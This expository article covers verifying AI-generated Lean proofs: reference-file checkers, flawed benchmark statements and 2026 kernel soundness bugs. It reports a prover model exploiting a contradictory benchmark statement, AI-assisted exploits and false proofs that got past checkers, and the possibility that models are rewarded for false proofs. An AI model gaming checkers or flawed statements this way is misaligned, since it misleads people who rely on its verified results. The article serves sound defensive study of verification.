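Rute opened his May 2025 discussion with a two-line file that proves "1 + 0 = 0" without any extra axioms. The first line makes the plus sign between natural numbers mean multiplication. The elaborator therefore translates the theorem into the low-level statement that 1 times 0 is 0, which is true, so the kernel rightly accepts it. lean4checker and `#print axioms` report no problems. Lean also uses the altered notation for output, so a reader who displays the theorem sees "1 + 0 = 0".

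Rute's remedy is a clean reference file in which the person who wants a theorem proved writes its statement, with `sorry` in place of the proof. The solver submits a second file containing a theorem of the same name, and a program compares the two low-level statements. The program would reject the submission in the example because its statement contains multiplication where the reference statement contains addition.

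According to Reservoir's *SafeVerify* page, SafeVerify replays a reference file and a submission, then looks in the submission for every declaration in the reference file. Each declaration's name, type and kind (theorem or definition) must match. Definitions must also have the same content, unless the reference file left them unfinished for the solver to complete. The submission may use only the three standard axioms. SafeVerify rejected a file posted by David Xu that redefined the square root sign to prove √2 = 2, because the statements differed. It also rejected DeepSeek's faulty miniF2F proof, reporting that the theorem was "not found in submission".

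Comparator, the official tool, also matches a submission against a reference file. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) recommends it as a step toward trustworthy evaluation but says that it does not address the `apply?` fault. That appears to conflict with the tests on the DeepSeek proofs, since any program that looks for the claimed theorem will detect that it is missing.

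Carneiro preferred to give the statement a name and have the proof refer to it:

```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop := ...
theorem rh_proof : RiemannHypothesis := ...
```

The first line defines a proposition without claiming that it is true. The proof then extends the environment that contains this definition, and the kernel only has to check whether `rh_proof` has the type `RiemannHypothesis`. The theorem can also spell out the statement in full instead of using the name, because the kernel can unfold the definition and confirm that the two are the same.

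He avoided the reference file partly because he expected the comparison to be difficult, since Lean handles two environments poorly when neither extends the other. He also disliked using `sorry` for the statement because it adds an apparent proof of the theorem to the environment, which a solver could cite. SafeVerify guards against this by rejecting `sorryAx`, but another checker might not. Ammanamanchi and colleagues make the same objection and recommend `proof_wanted`, a command that states a theorem without adding it to the environment.

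Carneiro's more basic complaint was that SafeVerify had no formal specification. He found its written description reasonable but wanted a precise account that would convince someone that a "pass" means a particular theorem has been proved. Rute agreed that nobody could talk about the tool's correctness without a specification, and said he had been trying to outline one.

Rute conceded less on practicality. AI developers and teachers rarely state a problem as a single named proposition. In many tasks, the solver must supply a definition, such as the answer to a competition problem or a program that meets a specification, as well as a proof. Carneiro suggested bundling the definition and the proof into one object. Rute said that this "gets really awkward really fast", and Carneiro agreed that it was not great, especially for definitions that work at several universe levels.

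Rute's approach has been more useful for AI benchmarks, and PutnamBench's official leaderboard has used SafeVerify for some submissions. Carneiro's approach works well for a famous conjecture that someone has carefully stated in advance, such as the Riemann hypothesis.

Rute and Carneiro disagreed less than their exchange suggests. Rute pointed out that Carneiro had already built a separation of this kind into Metamath Zero. In that system, one file contains the axioms, definitions and theorem statements, and is meant to be short enough for a person to read. A second file, which an untrusted program can generate, contains the proofs and any auxiliary results they need. The verifier checks that the second file proves the theorems stated in the first. A reader never has to look at the proof file, and nothing in it can change the meaning of the statements.

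### When the statement itself is wrong

All of these methods assume that the reference statement is right, and a second kernel will not notice if it is wrong.

An example from CombiBench, a benchmark of combinatorics problems, shows how small the mistake can be. The problem concerns an infinite word that repeats every N letters, where N is the smallest such number. The formal version required that the word not repeat after any smaller number of letters. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and every word matches itself after a shift of 0 letters. No word could meet the condition, so the assumptions were contradictory and any conclusion followed from them. According to Rute, the updated DeepSeek paper describes how the company's model exploited this contradiction. The benchmark's maintainers have since corrected the problem.

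Ammanamanchi and colleagues looked for such errors in 13 versions of five widely used benchmarks, with about 10,000 problems in all. Their programs flagged 4,833 possible faults. They confirmed 398 of these mechanically, for example by finding a counterexample or proving that the assumptions were contradictory. These counts can't be read as error rates, because many of the versions share problems and half of the confirmed faults are axioms in a single benchmark, DeepSeek's ProverBench.

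Many of the warnings concern Lean's conventions for arithmetic. In Lean's natural numbers, 2 − 3 equals 0, and dividing by zero also gives 0, so a formula copied from a textbook can change meaning without an error message. Other formal statements leave out part of the problem. One version of a 1983 Olympiad question includes the inequality but omits the part about when the two sides are equal.

Such errors can raise or lower scores. When Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements that were impossible to prove, DeepSeek's small model went from solving none to solving three. Statements that are too weak raise scores instead. The researchers also cite a case outside the benchmarks, in which Aristotle solved Problem 124 from the mathematician Paul Erdős's list in a weaker form than Erdős had intended. Nobody had noticed the difference until the system found a trivial proof.

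Language models can help find these mistakes, but they raise many false alarms. On 92 problems with known labels, GPT-5.2 caught 91 percent of the errors, yet only 24 percent of its warnings were correct. A person who understands both the mathematics and Lean still has to make the decision.

*ProofGate* (Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu, 2026) audited the axioms and the statements of published AI proofs separately. It checked 438 proofs from DeepSeek-Prover V2 and 197 from Kimina-Prover, and none contained `sorry`. (DeepSeek had by then withdrawn its faulty miniF2F proof.) All 438 DeepSeek proofs used only the three standard axioms, as did 186 of the Kimina proofs. The other 11 used `native_decide`.

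The statements did less well, as an automatic comparison of the English and Lean versions flagged 15.2 percent of the DeepSeek items from miniF2F's test set as mismatched. This figure is an estimate because the program scores similarity of meaning, but it is within 1.2 percentage points of a rate that human experts had found in separate work. The auditors had nothing to check from a third system, Goedel-Prover-V2, because the files its developers had released as proofs contained only the benchmark's statements, each followed by `sorry`.

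## Whether the checker itself can be trusted

If the kernel that checked a proof has a soundness bug, the theorem can be false even when the formal statement is right, the proof uses only the three standard axioms, and somebody has replayed every module.

Users have three safeguards against this. Running the same kernel again in a fresh process, as lean4checker does, exposes declarations that never reached the kernel, but it will repeat any mistake in how the kernel applies a rule. Running a second kernel written by a different programmer helps if the two kernels don't share the mistake. A proof that a checker follows the rules of Lean's logic rules out mistakes in the parts of the checker it covers.

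### Lean4Lean

No one ever reported a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel, and several external checkers could verify Lean 3 proofs. Lean 4 was an almost complete rewrite, according to Carneiro's full paper on Lean4Lean. The developers kept the C++ kernel but added features to make it faster, and these introduced some soundness bugs. The old external checkers no longer worked. Carneiro did not think more careful programming would solve the problem. He also expected little from testing, because soundness bugs tend to occur where the developer never considered that something could go wrong. He therefore set out to write a second kernel and prove it correct.

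Lean4Lean is written in Lean and can check all of Mathlib. It replays .olean files in the same way as lean4checker, but with its own kernel instead of the official one. On one thread of a laptop processor, the official kernel took 44.5 minutes to check Mathlib and the libraries it depends on, and Lean4Lean took 58.8 minutes, about a third longer. Carneiro says Lean4Lean is generally 20 to 50 percent slower, mainly because of the Lean compiler.

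Carneiro followed the official kernel's C++ code closely when he wrote Lean4Lean, so the two programs do the same things in the same order. They also share the data structure that represents expressions, and most of the oddities he found in one were also in the other. This similarity makes a proof about Lean4Lean good evidence about the official kernel, but it makes Lean4Lean a weaker independent check. Carneiro acknowledges that there are reasons not to use Lean for a "truly independent verifier".

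For the correctness proof, he first defined Lean's typing rules abstractly, as a relation written Γ ⊢ e : α, which means that the expression e has type α when its variables have the types listed in Γ. He then proved that the four central functions of Lean4Lean respect this relation:

- If the function that works out types returns α for e, then Γ ⊢ e : α holds.
- If the function that compares two expressions answers yes, the rules make them equal.
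- If either of the two functions that evaluate expressions turns e into e′, the rules make e and e′ equal.

These theorems concern only positive answers. The comparison function may fail to detect that two expressions are equal. The checker then rejects a valid proof, but that is not a soundness bug.

In an earlier version of the paper, Carneiro had defined the rules and proved some facts about them but had not verified these functions. The largest remaining gaps are inductive types, which users define by listing constructors, and the step that adds a new declaration to the environment. Nobody can use the kernel without that step, but he has proved only that Lean4Lean checks types correctly in an environment that is already fixed.

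The proof also needs a property called unique typing, which says that any two types of the same expression are equal under the rules. Carneiro thought he had proved this in his master's thesis, but the formalization exposed an error in one of the lemmas, and he now lists unique typing as a conjecture. The thesis's argument that Lean is consistent still holds because it can be made without the faulty lemma. Because of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, even a finished project could not prove inside Lean that Lean is consistent without further assumptions, so Carneiro is aiming for a proof that assumes certain very large infinite sets exist.

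The verification has already exposed a soundness bug, which Carneiro reported in May 2025. Lean stores a short numerical summary with every expression, and 20 bits of it record whether the expression contains variables bound outside it. Zero means there are none, which lets the kernel take shortcuts. If the expression was nested so deeply that the number did not fit in those bits, Lean printed an error and carried on with zero. The kernel could then treat an expression containing such variables as if it had none, and Carneiro used this to derive a contradiction.

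Carneiro found the bug when he tried to prove that one of the shortcuts was safe, failed, and worked out why. An ordinary test is unlikely to have produced an expression that deep. The developers made Lean crash instead of continuing. They also hid the definition of the function that computes the summary so that proofs can't unfold it, but Carneiro thinks this "at most masks the issue". His own proof still assumes something strictly false about the function that reads the 20 bits, although he says no program can reach the cases where the assumption fails.

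### Arithmetic in the kernel

In Lean's logic, the number 1,000 is the thousandth successor of zero. Calculating that way would be too slow, so the kernel recognizes ordinary numerals and uses GMP, a library for arithmetic with large integers, for addition, multiplication and other operations.

Carneiro complained in Voss's May 2025 thread on `native_decide` that the list of built-in operations "has been steadily expanding" and had caused "not one but two soundness bugs". Each built-in operation is a second definition of something Lean's library already defines, and a proof of False may follow if the two disagree. Lean4Lean supports 15 such functions but checks, for example, that whatever the library calls addition satisfies a + 0 = a and a + (n + 1) = (a + n) + 1. The official kernel omits this check. Carneiro regards the omission as technically unsound but hard to exploit, since an attacker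 would have to replace Lean's most basic library file.

According to Lean's release notes of August 21, 2026, versions of the GMP arithmetic library before 6.3.0 have faults that can, in rare cases, lead Lean to unsound results. The developers had been building the portable Linux version of Lean with GMP 6.1.2. They moved to 6.3.0 and limited the numbers that the kernel will compute to 128 megabytes each. A kernel that does its arithmetic without GMP would catch such an error. Lean4Lean might not, because it is a Lean program and normally uses GMP too.

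### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

On July 22 Lean's developers fixed a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with GPT-5.6 Sol. The kernel had not checked for stray variables in the hidden values of opaque declarations, which later proofs can't unfold. According to Lean's notes on version 4.32.1 (2026), the danger was limited because an attacker needed a metaprogram running in the same process as the kernel, and such a metaprogram already had more direct ways to cheat. Carneiro had warned about this situation in 2023. The bug did not affect the recommended check with Comparator.

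The next bug got past Comparator too. The Collatz conjecture states that every starting number eventually leads to 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and otherwise triple it and add one. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" that he had produced with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`, and it was accepted by both Lean and a week-old copy of nanoda, the external checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

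Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a small proof of False and reported the bug. The developers pushed a fix within an hour and released it the same day. De Moura then wrote a postmortem. Long parts of it appear in skybrian's forum post, *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

The bug concerned nested inductive types, in which the type being defined appears inside another type. A tree, for instance, can consist of a list of smaller trees. The kernel generates an auxiliary type (here, a special kind of list that holds only these trees) and checks that type. But some types have a parameter that none of their constructors uses. This parameter disappeared from the auxiliary type, so the kernel never checked the argument given for it. Lean's elaborator does check it, so ordinary source code could not trigger the bug, but a metaprogram could by sending the definition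 directly to the kernel.

Replay did not catch the flaw, because it sends the same definition to the same kernel. Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, used the flaw to prove 0 = 1 and found that leanchecker accepted the proof. Lean4Lean had the same bug because Carneiro had ported its treatment of inductive types from the official kernel.

Nanoda did check the parameter, but it had a different bug in how it handled projections, which are expressions that take one field out of a structured object. It did not verify that the object had the type named in the projection. Kumar's file used an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted, and put it in the place that the official kernel did not check. Jeremy Chen had independently reported the nanoda bug, which was fixed a week before Gopinathan reported the Lean bug.

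Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, although he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner suggested that both bugs surfaced in the same month because models had just become good enough to find them. De Moura wrote, "This is going to keep happening," in a comment that Brossard quotes.

### The August bugs

Lean's release notes of August 10, 2026 list several more kernel fixes. One corrected how the kernel handles universe levels that can turn out to be the level of statements. This bug, like the Collatz one, affected people who relied on Comparator without an external checker.

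The August 21 release closed three more ways to prove False. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who wrote an external checker for Lean 3 in 2017, reported them after using the company's internal models to attack the kernel.

One bug was in the kernel's record of earlier comparisons. If the kernel had found that a equals b and that b equals c, it recorded all three as equal. That is correct, but a direct comparison of a with c could still fail, so the kernel's answer depended on what it had compared before. A definition crafted to exploit this produced a recursor (the rule for induction over a type) whose stated type did not match how it computed. An OpenAI agent produced two different exploits, and nanoda rejects both.

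Another bug involved the test for whether something is a statement. Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal, so it must not let anyone extract data from a proof. Otherwise a proof containing 0 and a proof containing 1 would count as equal, and 0 would equal 1. When the kernel could not finish evaluating a type, it should have rejected the expression. Instead, it concluded that the type was not a statement and skipped this protection. Nanoda also accepted the false proof. The developers believe Lean4Lean does not have this bug.

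The last bug was in the software that runs compiled Lean programs. This software counts how many places use each object in memory, and the count could overflow and start again. On a computer with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could make Lean reuse memory that the kernel still needed.

| Bug and date of fix | Official kernel | nanoda | Lean4Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stray variables in opaque declarations (July 22) | Affected | Not reported | Not reported |
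| Unchecked parameter in nested types, used in the Collatz file (July 28) | Affected | Not affected, but older versions had a separate bug that the file also used | Affected |
| Universe levels that can become the level of statements (August 10) | Affected | Apparently not affected | Not reported |
| Comparisons that depended on earlier ones (August 21) | Affected | Rejects both known exploits | Not reported |
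| Faulty test for statements (August 21) | Affected | Affected | Believed not affected |
| Overflow in the count of memory uses (August 21) | Affected | Not affected | Not reported, but it runs on the same software |

The gaps in the last column matter because Carneiro's paper describes the same method of remembering comparisons that the official kernel used, so Lean4Lean may well have needed that fix too.

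According to Lean's notes of September 14, 2026, all three of Selsam's bugs require deliberately constructed input. They matter to someone checking a stranger's proof, but not to someone compiling their own. The string-handling fault that Trail of Bits described in September was outside the kernel, and Lean4Lean would not have accepted the resulting proof because it doesn't support `native_decide`.

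### More kernels, a proved kernel or a smaller one

De Moura's answer is to use many independent kernels. He argued after the Collatz case that checking with a second kernel still works, since the false proof needed a different bug in each of two programs, but users must keep both programs up to date. Lean's June 2026 presentation makes the same case and lists kernels including Lean4Lean and two Rust programs, nanoda and nanobruijn. If two kernels give different results for the same proof, at least one has a fault that its developers can look for.

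The developers compare such programs on a public site, the Lean Kernel Arena, which tests whether each one accepts valid proofs and rejects invalid ones. One invalid file, described in Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nat-rec-rules"*, contains a false rule for induction over the natural numbers. A checker that mistakenly compares the rule with itself will find a match and then accept a proof of False. Nanoda rejects the file, according to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanoda"*.

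A good score is evidence only against mistakes that somebody has already written a test for. Using several kernels can also add less assurance than their number suggests, because they may share code. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"* reports that sonanoda rejected all 49 invalid files, but sonanoda's developers started from nanoda's code and may have inherited its undiscovered bugs.

De Moura's argument is very strong for honest proofs, because an accidental error is unlikely to trigger bugs in two separate programs at the same point. But an attacker can study both programs and write a file that gets past them, as Kumar's file showed. The official kernel and nanoda had the same faulty test for statements, so a single trick worked on both. Each additional kernel makes an attack harder, but nobody can say by how much.

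Carneiro's approach would remove this uncertainty for the parts of the checker that he verifies. He could not have proved that Lean4Lean handles inductive types correctly while the check on the unused parameter was missing, just as his earlier proof failed because of the 20-bit number. But he had copied that code and not yet verified it. In September 2026, inductive types were still among the last major parts that had not been formalized.

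A finished proof would still not cover the compiler or the software underneath, where the memory bug was. Carneiro said in Voss's thread that trusting a running program from the ground up takes something like CakeML, a verified programming language, or his own Metamath Zero, and that this was "not in lean's future". Kumar coauthored one such system, Candle, a verified version of the proof assistant HOL Light, which his company uses. Max, one of the two people behind the wager on Lean bugs, described the Collatz file as a cheeky part of that company's launch.

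Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, thinks the kernel should do less. His Machine Logic post on the Collatz case is titled *Why is it all in the kernel?* He was careful not to gloat, since Isabelle has had soundness bugs too and might have a severe one tomorrow.

Lean's history supports him. Lean 3 translated nested types into simpler ones before they reached the kernel, and Lean 4 moved this work into the kernel for speed. The Collatz bug was in that code. Projections and built-in arithmetic are also Lean 4 additions, and both have caused problems. The older method was slow, though, and could not handle every definition that Lean 4 allows. Carneiro describes the same history but does not recommend changing Lean's rules, because of the burden on existing users.

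Breitner is trying to get some of the benefit without removing anything. His program lean-inductive-models translates inductive types into simpler forms after Lean has accepted them, so a simpler checker can examine the result. It catches both exploits of the comparison bug. The official kernel now also checks the recursors it generates, which it used to add to the environment unchecked.

These proposals are compatible, and Carneiro's paper argues for both independent kernels and verification. De Moura's is the only one of the three that is ready to use for a proof that someone needs to trust today. Verification has the better long-term prospects against AI systems that can search several kernels at once for a common weakness.

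### Has a bug carried a false theorem into mathematics?

No accepted AI-generated theorem is known to have depended on a kernel bug. Rute wrote in December 2025 that AI systems had rarely exploited Lean's quirks so far. The 2026 bugs became known through reports to the developers and a three-day stunt.

On August 1, four days after the Collatz fix, OpenAI published solutions to ten problems that had seen no progress on their main results for at least a decade. Willison (2026) noted in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that the solutions came with Lean versions. The Lean kernel in use that day still contained the bugs that the developers fixed later in the month. Anyone can recheck a published Lean proof with a newer kernel, and Brossard advised organizations with security-critical proofs to do this.

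It is less clear whether AI systems have found such bugs without being asked. In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, the September 2026 post that announced the wager, Max noted that OpenAI had not made clear whether it found all its bugs deliberately. Some might have surfaced because a model in training was rewarded for a false proof.

Max is betting that a flawed AI proof will get past Lean experts. He has a background in computer security and thinks no system is ever fully secure, citing Rowhammer, an attack that corrupts a computer's memory by exploiting the physics of the chip. The terms of the bet favor him somewhat, because either a bug in Lean or a subtly wrong theorem statement would count. Thomas admits he gave little thought to wrong statements.

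Thomas also expects more soundness bugs, but he thinks the files that exploit them will look strange when inspected. His example is the malformed type in the Collatz file. If someone prints the definition as Lean source code and compiles it, the elaborator reports an error before the kernel is involved. Lean's editor also fails when a user tries to interact with the definition.

The Collatz file was easy to single out for this kind of inspection because a sudden disproof of a famous conjecture makes people suspicious. A false lemma deep inside a long and otherwise correct proof would attract much less attention. Thomas worries about a small exploit hidden in a very large body of code, now that language models can easily produce 100 million lines.
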